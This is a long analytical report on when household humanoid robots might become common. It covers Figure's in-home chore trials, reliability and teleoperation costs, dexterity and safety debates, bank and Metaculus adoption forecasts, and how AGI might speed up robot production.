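Because everything else stayed the same, the jump from 8% to 56% is strong evidence that data from people helps a robot work in unfamiliar homes. The percentages for the three chores are harder to compare because the toy task has many more steps. If success with each toy is independent of the others, a 40% chance of collecting all 14 means about a 94% chance per toy. By the same calculation, a 62% chance of success with all four towels means about 89% per towel. The robot was probably better at toys than at towels, even though the toy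 task has the lowest score.

Sunday Robotics reports that its ACT-2 system folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62%. The tests used different garments and standards, so this doesn't prove that Sunday's robot is better, but the difference is too large to come from counting single items instead of sets of four.

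Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, responded to Figure's results by saying that useful work requires both generalization and reliability, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Nikolai Ensslen, who also develops humanoids, took Figure's failures as proof that robots trained by imitation can't generalize. Zhao's point is harder to answer than Ensslen's, which seems wrong because a system that can't generalize at all would not make two out of three beds in houses it has never seen.

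The design also left a lot untested. Figure tuned a separate version of the model for each chore, so no single version had to do all three, and the robot did not have to decide what needed doing. Each home saw fewer than five of the 140 attempts at each chore on average, too few to show whether a particular family would get a steady 56% success rate or a robot that can handle its sofa but never its bed. The Chinese outlet's reporter thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show apartments. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that a family's house would add children, pets, stairs and hot appliances. Figure has said that it has not solved general humanoid robotics, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*.

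In a second experiment, Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount, and accurately predicted the largest model's error from the smaller models' errors. But this was the error in predicting a robot's next action, not the share of chores finished, so forecasters can't use the experiment to estimate when robots will finish 95% of chores.

### From one chore to a week of chores

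Suppose a household gives its robot five chores a day, or 35 a week, and each independently has the same chance of success. The chance that all five succeed in a day is the success rate raised to the fifth power. The expected number of failures in a week is 35 times the failure rate.

| Success per chore | All five succeed on a given day | Failures per week | Chance of a week without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
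| 56% | 6% | 15.4 | Practically zero |
| 80% | 33% | 7 | 0.04% |
| 95% | 77% | 1.75 | 17% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.35 | 70% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.035 | 97% |

At a 56% success rate, the owner deals with about two failures a day and has fewer than three days without a failure in seven weeks. At 95%, the robot still fails nearly twice a week. Most people would probably call it dependable at around 99%, when it fails about once every three weeks.

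The second and fourth columns assume that failures are independent, which they rarely are. If the robot did everything right in 56% of homes and nothing right in the others, the average would still be 15.4 failures a week per home, but 56% of owners would never see a failure. The average success rate is the same whether failures are independent or concentrated in certain homes, so a buyer would also want to know how results varied from home to home.

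If a robot noticed each failure and had the same chance of success on every attempt, a second attempt would raise its success rate from 56% to 81%, and a third would raise it to 91%. Helix 2.5 already steps back, changes its stance or walks around the bed to correct mistakes, and its 56% success rate includes those corrections. Trying again doesn't help if the robot fails for the same reason each time, or if the first attempt broke a glass.

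### People who fill the gap from a distance

Until home robots fail less often, remote operators can take over the tasks the AI can't do. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, NEO needed an operator throughout its early press trial, but 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said it will do most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests, as a rough rule, that any task longer than 30 seconds was probably too much for NEO to do alone at the time of writing.

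The cost of human help depends on how often the robot fails. For example, if a remote worker costs the company $20 an hour and spends 15 minutes fixing each failed chore, each failure costs $5. These figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Success per chore | Remote work per home per week | Cost per home per month | Full-time workers for 10,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 3.9 hours | $334 | about 960 |
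| 95% | 26 minutes | $38 | about 110 |

At 56%, wages would use up two thirds of NEO's $499 monthly subscription before 1X had paid for the robot. At 95%, they would be a minor expense. A company can pay people to cover a small gap for years, but it can cover a large one only for as long as investors will fund it.

1X also uses each session to train its AI. Børnich describes this as a kind of social contract in which early customers provide data from their homes, although SMARTmania reports that they can refuse. Owners can also steer the robot themselves with a headset, so no stranger is involved, but they still have to do the work of controlling it.

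Accepting an Expert means giving up more privacy than the promised blurring of faces might suggest. The Expert can hear through the robot's microphones as well as see, and blurring faces doesn't hide the letters on the kitchen table. Lights on the robot's head change color during a session so that people in the room know someone is connected. Defenders compare this to letting in a cleaner or a plumber. The comparison is reasonable for a scheduled visit, but the robot and its cameras stay in the house afterwards, and hackers might gain access to the robot.

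### Can humanoids learn to use their hands?

Some roboticists doubt that more data of the present kind will make humanoids reliable. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. AI learned to recognize speech and images from huge numbers of examples, but engineers first put those examples into a form based on human hearing and vision, using a century of work on recording and transmitting sound and pictures. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

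Brooks then argues that dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In one laboratory video, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she takes about four times as long and fumbles repeatedly. Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn to choose their next action directly from what they currently sense, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, or after September 2035.

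The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because the woman had learned to light matches with full feeling in her fingers and suddenly had to do without it. One reader of the essay objected that a machine that has never had touch might learn the task from other signals. Another mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is still far from what factory work or nursing requires.

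Developers have partly answered Brooks by adding touch. Figure gave an earlier robot force feedback, which Figure's *Scaling Helix* calls "a basic sense of touch". Its current robot has touch sensors and cameras in its hands, and *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the robot can pick out individual pills. Brooks's description of Figure as relying on vision alone no longer fits its robots, though it still fits the video in Index.

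They also defend learning from video. Figure's *Project Go-Big*, the plan Brooks attacked, reported that a robot had learned to navigate from human video alone. Physical Intelligence found that human examples help once a model has learned from many varied robot tasks. With little or no such training, the model treats a human hand and a robot arm as almost unrelated.

Helix 2.5 is evidence against Brooks's view on the value of human video, but weaker evidence against his view on touch. His essay quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding towels and T-shirts needs only a simple pinch and a precision of one to three centimeters. Figure's standard for a well-folded towel was an inch (2.5 centimeters). Figure therefore tested a chore that the critics had already said robots could learn without touch.

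A better test is Holson's list of tasks that any eight-year-old can do, which Brooks uses as evidence of how far robots have to go. By February 2026, Physical Intelligence's robots had attempted a number of these tasks and averaged about 52%. One robot put a key in a lock and turned it, which Holson had considered extremely hard without force sensing, though it was five times slower than a person and had probably trained on that lock. Brooks had told a reader that current approaches would not be able to learn such tasks at all. That claim now looks too strong, but his date for profitable use could still be right.

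### Is it safe to stand next to one?

Brooks also objects that walking humanoids are dangerous when they fall, a problem better hands would not solve. Most of them balance using powerful motors and stiff legs, and in a fall the energy that was keeping the robot upright can instead swing its metal limbs at high speed. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass and falls twice as far, so it hits the floor with 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot, which is more space than many bedrooms allow.

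NEO's design addresses some of this. It is 168 centimeters tall but weighs only 30 kilograms, and it has a soft body and artificial tendons that limit its force. A 60-kilogram robot of the same height and build would fall with twice the energy. NEO can still fall, though, and almost did while closing a dishwasher in the early press trial. In the comments on Brooks's essay, someone from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, described a 24-month plan for a robot that can safely work beside people in industry, and called that timeline conservative. Brooks told him not to expect it that soon.

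Figure's staff do go near its robots. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Helix 2.5 video in which a person hands the robot a basket. But a few hundred attempts can't show that a home robot is safe. Even if none of the 420 attempts had injured anyone, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 140 per chore, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a household with 35 chores a week would have an injury about every four weeks. To show that such a household would have less than one injury in ten years, a company would need about 55,000 chores in a row without one. Ten thousand robots in customers' homes could do that many in little more than a day, but the customers would be taking the risk.

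## When would home robots be common, and what counts as common?

About 10% of US households could own a humanoid robot by 2050, according to Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025). Bank of America projects almost two billion humanoids in homes worldwide in 2060, enough for most of today's homes.

Whether home robots are common depends on the share of households that have one, but few published figures give that share. Most are counts of robots or dollar amounts, and many include factory robots, so readers have to convert them before comparing them.

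### What the numbers count

Robot vacuums show how much measures of "common" can differ. iRobot introduced the Roomba in 2002, according to Connectivity Standards Alliance's *iRobot Corporation*. By 2016, robots made up 20% of the worldwide vacuum market, according to iRobot's chief executive, cited in Farber (2016), *Robot Vacuums Are on the Rise*. But around 2018, only 5% to 6% of US broadband households had a robot vacuum, according to Parks Associates' *A Home Robot Could Be Amazon's Next Gamble*.

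Robot vacuums could make up a fifth of the vacuum market and be in only a twentieth of homes. Market share covers what people buy in one year, and if it is measured by revenue, an expensive robot counts for more than a cheap upright. Household penetration, the share of households that own a product, also depends on the households that keep their old vacuums.

Projections for humanoids use five measures:

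- Annual shipments are the robots that makers send out in one year.
- Cumulative sales are all the robots sold so far, including broken ones.
- Units in use leave out the robots that owners have scrapped. If robots last ten years, keeping three billion in use takes 300 million sales a year.
- Market value is an amount of money, which may include parts and repairs.
- Household penetration counts homes, so a home with two robots counts once.

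Market value is the hardest measure to convert into a number of homes with robots, because it can rise in a forecast while the number of robots stays the same. In 2025 Morgan Stanley expected a $5 trillion market and about a billion humanoids in use by 2050. A year later it had raised the market value by half, to $7.5 trillion, but still expected a billion humanoids, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

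### The banks' projections

Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) gives an often repeated market value, up from the bank's previous projection of $6 billion. The bank also raised its forecast for 2035 shipments fourfold to 1.4 million robots. Dividing the market value by shipments gives about $27,000 per robot.

| Projection | Date made | All humanoids | In homes |
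|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2030 | February 2024 | 250,000 shipped that year | Almost none |
| Bank of America, 2030 | March 2026 | 1.2 million shipped that year | No separate figure |
| Goldman Sachs, 2035 | February 2024 | 1.4 million shipped that year | No separate figure |
| Bank of America, 2035 | March 2026 | 10 million shipped that year | No separate figure |
| Morgan Stanley, 2050 | May 2025 | About 1 billion in use | 80 million (8%) |
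| Bank of America, 2060 | March 2026 | 3 billion in use | 1.9 billion (62%) |

Goldman's forecast is mainly about work outside the home. The bank calculated that if robots replaced 5% to 15% of workers in car factories and dangerous jobs, demand would be 1.1 to 3.5 million units. The full report, Du and Isayama's *Humanoid Robot*, assumes that robots meet the demand for housework and elderly care only in an optimistic "blue-sky" scenario. But in its summary, Goldman expects consumer sales to pass a million a year in "just over a decade". Households would then go from buying almost no robots in 2030 to being the main buyers only about five years later.

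Goldman's total has hardly changed since. Goldman Sachs' *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) puts a 30% Korean share of 2035 production at 412,000 robots, which implies about 1.4 million worldwide. The research firm Interact Analysis expects just over 700,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026). Bank of America's forecast of 10 million for the same year is seven times Goldman's figure and about 14 times Interact's.

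Bank of America Institute's projection of 300 million humanoids in use by 2040 requires faster growth than its yearly shipment forecasts show for 2035. Those forecasts add up to about 29 million shipments from 2025 to 2035, so makers would have to sell at least 271 million more from 2036 to 2040. Sales would have to grow by about 63% a year and reach about 115 million in 2040, more than the number of cars the world makes in a year. In the bank's forecasts, growth slows to 43% by 2035. If it stayed at that rate, the 2040 total would be about 194 million, even if no robots were scrapped.

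The three billion figure also appeared a year before those shipment forecasts, in The Star's *Three billion humanoid robots in service worldwide by 2060?* (2025). The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*, overstates the forecast by referring to owners. The bank compared numbers of machines, and 38% of the humanoids would belong to factories and service businesses. Lichtenberg's article is more careful about timing and calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story".

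Morgan Stanley's household forecast is the easiest to use because it gives a share of homes. It assumes one humanoid per household, so 15 million robots would reach about 10% of US homes in 2050. If every owner had two, the same 15 million would reach 5%. Ownership would range from 3% of households earning $50,000 to $75,000 a year to 33% of those earning over $200,000. (The figures for China don't fit together. The bank gives 3% of households and about four million robots, but China has nearly 500 million households, and 3% of them would be about 15 million.)

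The forecast also assumes high prices. Morgan Stanley put the cost of a humanoid in rich countries at $200,000 in 2024, falling to $150,000 by 2028 and $50,000 by 2050. 1X already charges $20,000 for NEO, but NEO isn't dependable. If a dependable robot sold at that price, 10% would probably be too low. A more capable machine may well cost more, though, since Bank of America estimates that the parts alone for a Chinese-built humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025.

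The two banks disagree most about homes. Morgan Stanley forecasts 80 million household robots in 2050, while Bank of America forecasts 1.9 billion in 2060. Getting from the first number to the second would take growth of 37% a year for a decade.

### Who gains from a high figure?

Banks that publish these forecasts also do business with the companies in them. *Race to Infinite Labor* (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues, 2026) is a report on humanoids from the investment bank William Blair. On the first page, William Blair discloses that it does and seeks business with companies it covers and may have a conflict of interest. The report has a chapter on ways to invest in humanoids. Robot makers also need investors, and in March 2026 the Chinese company Unitree filed to raise 4.2 billion yuan on the stock market.

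Suppliers have a similar interest. A vice president at RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, believes that "many homes" will have a humanoid, though probably not until 2030 (Buntz, 2025, *The $15 billion bet*). "Many" could mean 50,000 homes or 50 million. The World Economic Forum's *Humanoid robots offer both disruption and promise* cites unnamed estimates that "billions" of humanoids could be operating by 2040, at least six times Bank of America's figure for that year.

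A bank that benefits from high forecasts can still be right, and the banks are sometimes cautious. Morgan Stanley has warned investors that humanoid makers could end up with too much factory capacity, and its analyst Adam Jonas calls the household forecast "much more conservative" than the industry forecast.

### Sales to homes by the end of 2030

In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected 3.47 million humanoids to be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Even if Americans bought all of them, one per household, 2.7% of the about 130 million US households would have one. If Americans bought a third of them, the share would be 0.9%.

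The forecast of 3.47 million is very high compared with the banks' forecasts. Bank of America's forecast shipments from 2025 to 2030 add up to 2.9 million for *all* uses, and it expects factories and service businesses to buy humanoids before households do. It also cites an estimate that 72% of humanoid installations in 2027 will be in logistics, manufacturing and the car industry. Retail, services and special purposes account for another 20%, which leaves at most 8% for homes.

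Production limits support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many humanoids the world could build if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière consider it clearly achievable to go from about 200,000 a year to between 1.5 and 3 million a year by the end of 2030. With steady growth between those rates, total output over the three years would be roughly 2 to 3 million for all uses. To sell 3.47 million to homes alone, makers would need a rate closer to the 5 to 10 million a year that Denain and Rivière call plausible if parts suppliers expand aggressively. The Metaculus figure is over a year old and comes from a small group, so it may have changed a lot.

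A newer Metaculus question, listed in *Questions by exmateriae*, the profile of one of the site's expert forecasters, asks whether there will be "a large diffusion of robotics in the US household market before 2033". In early December 2026, its 18 forecasters expected 3.77 criteria to be fulfilled. That count can't be converted into a share of homes, and the question's title covers robotics in general, not just humanoids, so the forecast is best quoted with its criteria.

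### The S-shaped curve

New products usually spread through homes along an S-shaped curve. Few households buy at first. Sales then speed up as prices fall and people see the product in use, and they slow down once most of the households that want one have it. A common formula for this is the logistic curve:

share of homes in year *t* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, the share of homes that will ever own the product. The midpoint *m* is the year in which ownership reaches half of *L*, and *k* sets how fast ownership grows. If the ceiling is 100%, going from 1% to 10% of homes takes 2.4/*k* years and going from 10% to 50% takes 2.2/*k*. With a *k* of 0.3, those steps take about eight and seven years.

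Early sales are a poor guide to the ceiling. In the invented example below, both curves have a *k* of 0.3, but on one, only a fifth of households ever want a robot.

| Year | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 2045 | Ceiling 20%, midpoint 2039.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2035 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 2040 | 18% | 11% |
| 2050 | 82% | 19% |

In 2030 nobody could use sales figures to tell which of these two futures was coming, and even in 2035 they differ by less than one percentage point. If a forecaster fits a curve to the first few years of humanoid sales to predict when 50% of homes will have one, the date depends mostly on the ceiling the forecaster chose for the curve.

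### How long did earlier products take?

Older products give some idea of realistic adoption speeds, though the data are rough. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2026) combines various sources, and P2P Foundation's *Technology Adoption Statistics Show Acceleration over Time* is a wiki page. According to the wiki, mobile phones went from 10% to 96% adoption in the 25 years to 2019, so they were at 10% in about 1994. A logistic curve through those two points has a *k* of 0.215 and reaches 50% in 2004. The estimates for computers use the same method with the wiki's figures of 20% in 1992 and 89% in 2016.

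| Product in the US | First sale or release | Time to 10% | Time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer | 1977 | About 9 years (estimate) | About 25 years (estimate) |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | About 11 years | About 21 years (estimate) |
| Robot vacuum | 2002 | 16 to 23 years | Not reached after 24 years |
| Smart speaker | 2014 | Less than 11 years | Not reached after 11 years |
| Generative AI chatbot | 2022 | Less than 3.3 years | Less than 3.3 years |

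The robot vacuum is the device in the table most similar to a household humanoid, and it has spread slowly. Ownership was 5% to 6% around 2018. YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners* found that 15% of Americans owned one in May 2025, so ownership passed 10% sometime between those dates. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) reported 13% for February 2026, compared with 35% for smart speakers. Pew counted devices that people said used AI, so it may have missed some simpler vacuums.

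Appliances that save housework have often spread more slowly than those that provide entertainment. Bowden and Offer (1994), in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, found this pattern in the United States and Britain from the 1920s onward. One explanation is that people value an hour of entertainment more than an hour of housework saved. Another is that the whole family enjoyed a television, whereas a washing machine mainly helped the housewife, who often did not control the money.

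Price mattered too. In 1951 an average electric refrigerator in Britain cost a male manual worker about nine weeks' wages, and in 1953 only about 8% of people or families with a shared income owned one, according to Scott and Pavlisa (2025) in *Labor-saving durables, women's labor-force participation, and government macroeconomic policy*. Income was the main predictor of ownership. Homeowners were about four times as likely as private renters to have a refrigerator, partly because their kitchens had room for one. British governments also held sales back with taxes and limits on credit, and ownership rose considerably when they relaxed these in the 1970s.

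For someone earning $1,200 a week, a $20,000 robot costs almost 17 weeks' pay. Humanoids could spread faster than refrigerators did, partly because a monthly subscription avoids the large single payment. A humanoid could also do the work of several machines, but only if it is dependable.

### From 10,000 robots to a tenth of US homes

This illustrative example ignores demand and considers only how quickly sales can add up. Suppose makers sell 10,000 household humanoids in the United States in the first year, and sales then grow by the same factor *g* every year. Total sales after *n* years are:

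10,000 × (*g*^*n* − 1) / (*g* − 1)

One robot in each of 10% of US homes means 13 million robots.

| Growth in annual sales | Years until total sales reach 13 million |
|---|---|
| Triple every year | 7.2 |
| Double every year | 10.4 |
| Grow 50% a year | 16.0 |
| Grow 20% a year | 30.5 |

If 2027 were the first year, annual tripling would put robots in 10% of homes in early 2034, and annual doubling would do so in 2037. The 20% row is close to the current growth of a mature product, home cleaning robots, whose shipments rose 20.1% in 2025, according to IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026).

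The date depends more on how fast sales grow than on how many robots are sold in the first year. If sales double annually, selling 100,000 robots in the first year instead of 10,000 brings the date forward by only about three years. Scrapped robots also make little difference while sales are doubling. Even if every robot lasted only five years, about 97% of all robots ever sold would still be in use, because most would be new.

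Continued doubling would take ownership from 10% to 50% of homes in just over two years. That is very unlikely, because makers would be running out of eager buyers by then, so a logistic curve would be a better forecast. Even the first ten years of doubling would be hard to achieve, because in the tenth year makers would have to sell 5.1 million robots to American homes alone, about 320 times the 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimate the world made in 2025.

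### Brooks's four time scales

Rodney Brooks thinks people expect all this too soon because they mix up different kinds of progress. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay from August, distinguishes four:

- Research ideas take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes much longer. The first computational models of neurons date from 1943, about 80 years before today's language models.
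- Hype can build in months. Advertisements for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses within about a year.
- Deployment at scale starts from a well-engineered product. Software typically takes 20 years or more, and hardware takes longer.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale.

His main hardware example is the driverless car. He saw a talk about one driving on a German freeway in 1987 and rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny fraction of the city's cars.

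On this view, the 20 years of deployment don't begin with NEO's first delivery, because NEO isn't yet a solidly engineered product. If they begin in August 2032, the Metaculus median date for a reliable household robot, mass adoption would come in 2052 at the earliest.

A reader asked whether these cycles are getting shorter, and Brooks replied that everyone in his examples had made the same "this time is different" mistake. His reply doesn't address the evidence that software can be widely adopted in less than twenty years. Generative AI had reached 58% of US internet households by February 2026, according to Parks Associates, a little over three years after ChatGPT came out. Smartphones, which became popular after the first iPhone in 2007, are now in 97% of US households, according to CTA's *2026 U.S. Consumer Technology Ownership & Market Potential* (2026).

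Generative AI is a weak precedent for robots, though, because it runs on devices people already own and most use it for free. Only 16% of the households that used it had paid for it, or about 9% of internet households. People won't be able to try humanoids at home for free on that scale.

The case for faster hardware progress rests mostly on China. It had more than 140 robot makers in 2025, and they launched over 330 humanoid models, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Chinese companies already sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American maker Boston Dynamics. China can also build a factory in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's 2026 humanoid shipments from 14,000 at the start of the year to 50,000 by June, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley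 doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026).

Denain and Rivière found that humanoid production had been doubling every six months. Simply extending that trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but they don't trust it, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They also found a bottleneck in reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid in their estimate needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if no other industry used any. Suppliers can expand, but more dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. (These estimates leave out any help from advanced AI in building factories.)

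Cheap mass production also doesn't guarantee that households will buy humanoids. IDC's *The Rise of Chinese Smart Vacuum Giants* (2025) reports that Chinese brands took over the robot vacuum market with low prices and frequent new models. Makers worldwide now ship tens of millions of cleaning robots a year, yet only about one American in seven has a robot vacuum, which is far cheaper than a humanoid and works without a remote operator.

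If humanoids spread as fast as mobile phones did, counting from a first NEO delivery at the end of 2026, they would be in 10% of US homes around the end of 2037. At the robot vacuum's pace, they would reach 10% between 2042 and 2049. If the count starts instead from a reliable robot in August 2032, the dates become 2043 at the phone's pace and 2048 to 2055 at the vacuum's. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 10% by 2050 therefore roughly matches the vacuum's pace, and a date in the 2030s requires people to adopt humanoids at least as readily as they adopted mobile phones.

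## Would AGI bring household robots sooner?

AGI would probably bring household robots sooner, because the software that controls them seems to be a bigger obstacle than their bodies. How much sooner depends on how long it would take to develop hands and batteries, build factories and run safety tests, even with a very capable AI working on them. The two arrival dates are therefore linked, and the median forecasts alone don't show which will come first.

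### When the definition decides the order

Metaculus's stricter definition of AGI requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so AGI by that definition can't arrive before a robot with skilled hands. It could still arrive before a household robot, since a robot that assembles models on a bench doesn't have to climb stairs or avoid pets. Definitions limited to mental work, such as LEAP's, allow AGI to arrive before or after either kind of robot.

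Even those definitions may involve more physical skill than they seem to, because some remote jobs consist of operating robots. 1X's Experts, for example, steer robots through other people's kitchens. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since jobs like animation and mechanical engineering already demand real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, he concedes that someone could define AGI to leave out operating machines, but he doubts that developers will end up with a system with such uneven abilities.

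If he is right, an AGI should be able to do at least as much with NEO as an Expert can, without the owner paying a stranger to operate it. That would be a big improvement, but it might not be enough. In the early press trial, NEO took two minutes on one piece of clothing with a person steering, which is probably more than five times as long as a human would take, the limit set by the Manifold market. Some of that slowness came from how clumsy it is to steer by headset, but nobody knows how much.

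### Moravec's observation

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to expect machines to master reasoning well before physical tasks. In a passage from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, quoted in the blog post *Moravecs Paradox*, he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that getting them to see and move as well as a one-year-old was much harder and perhaps impossible. His explanation was that evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how difficult they are.

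The pattern has lasted. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1996 needed a person to move its pieces. So did the program that beat the world Go champion twenty years later. Today's language models can solve olympiad problems but can't write down the answers with a pencil.

Robot learning has weakened the observation without overturning it. Physical Intelligence's robots did most of the tasks on Benjie Holson's list within months. He has since published a harder list, which no robot has completed, according to Binder. In February 2026, Unitree's humanoids performed a synchronized martial arts routine with people at a Beijing gala, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up*. A month later, Quanta Magazine asked two researchers behind the humanoids Atlas and Digit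 whether their robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?*, 2026). One answered "Not reliably", and the other did not think the problem was fully solved.

Precise handwork is also difficult for robots. In June 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, from only 19 forecasters. Many hobbyists can build one in an afternoon. The main reason for delay listed with the forecast is that a robot would need to handle several parts at once with millimeter precision.

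Moravec described which tasks are harder for machines that people program. His observation is a good reason to expect AI to master desk work before physical work, but it gives no estimate of how long robots will take once AI can do robotics research itself.

### What AGI could speed up

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and self-driving cars, disagree about why humanoids are so limited now. Cotra mostly blames their software, while Lee blames their hardware much more than she does. A software update could dramatically improve robots already in people's homes if Cotra is right, but their owners would need new robots if Lee is.

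Binder agrees with Cotra. His best evidence is that some amputees farm, weld and do construction work with a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers on a cable and almost no sense of touch. This is a good reply to Brooks's argument that dexterity depends on the thousands of touch sensors in a human hand, but it is incomplete because a wearer can feel the pull of the cable through the harness, and a robot would need its own sensors for that.

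AGI could help most by easing the shortage of robot training data. Developers trained language models on a vast amount of existing text, but there is no comparable store of recorded movements and forces. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario written over three Sundays, suggests several ways to produce more data. AI could write better simulated environments, companies could pay large numbers of people to do physical tasks while wearing cameras and sensors, or warehouses full of robots could practice while AI models grade them. Simulations could improve before AGI arrives. One reader of Binder's series argued that poorly simulated physics holds back virtual training, and that fixing it mostly takes programming and physics, at which AI is already strong.

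Cotra expects a larger change. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that once AI has taken over AI research, the resulting systems will need orders of magnitude less data to learn new skills, including operating robots. If a robot needs 10,000 demonstrations of a chore today, a hundredfold improvement would reduce that to 100, which a family could provide in three weeks at five a day. She then expects the main limits to be installing the AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

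AGI could also improve the robots. Binder imagines it operating early versions, reporting exactly what goes wrong and designing better ones. He thinks this would add little delay, because engineers could do it during the years it takes to build the factories.

### How many robots could factories build?

Binder's forecast for those factories starts from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Today a new factory needs people to staff it, so the economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. If factories could also make the robots that staff them, the economy could reinvest far more, and Binder calculates that its physical output could double about once a year. Growth would start more slowly, because few suitable robots or machine tools exist yet. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double.

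Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* uses a much simpler method. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing around 1,500 kilograms each. If car factories could turn half that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

| Estimate | What starts the growth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, from factories and parts | Sudden demand at the end of 2027 | 1.5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 |
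| Denain and Rivière, from past surges | Sudden demand at the end of 2027 | 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 |
| Binder | AGI | Tens of millions of robots a year within "a few years" |
| Todd | Massive economic incentives | About 1 billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years |
| Lee | A prototype with human physical abilities | 100 million to 1 billion robots in total after 10–20 years |

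Most of the past surges happened in wartime. Annual growth in American fighter plane production, for example, rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold in the Second World War. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, so AGI could push production above their figures. But their work shows why weight is a poor guide to robot production. Even if demand raised precision gear output 10- to 30-fold, there would be enough gears for only 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, less than 2% of Todd's total. Todd himself warns that a single part could become the bottleneck.

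AI chips could be another limit on this kind of growth. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* had expected them to be the main one, though on balance he thought growth would still be fairly fast. A note on a repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), makes the criticism that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, and it applies to Todd's calculation too.

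Few of these robots might go to homes at first. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing someone paid $30 an hour, earns back its price in six weeks. In a home with ten hours of chores a week, valued at the same wage, it would take almost two years. Factories could easily outbid families for robots, and Binder expects a scramble for machinery to raise the prices of physical goods in the short run. For a few years, AGI could make household robots much more capable but harder to buy.

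### Why homes might still have to wait

Lee's doubts are mostly about durability. He describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. If an elbow motor wears out every week, the robot isn't worth owning, no matter how intelligent it is. An AGI could design a better motor quickly, but somebody would still have to run it for months to find out how it wears.

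He also mentions Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along sidewalks. When he saw them six years earlier, they worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back. Better AI would help with reliability and maintenance, but less with profits.

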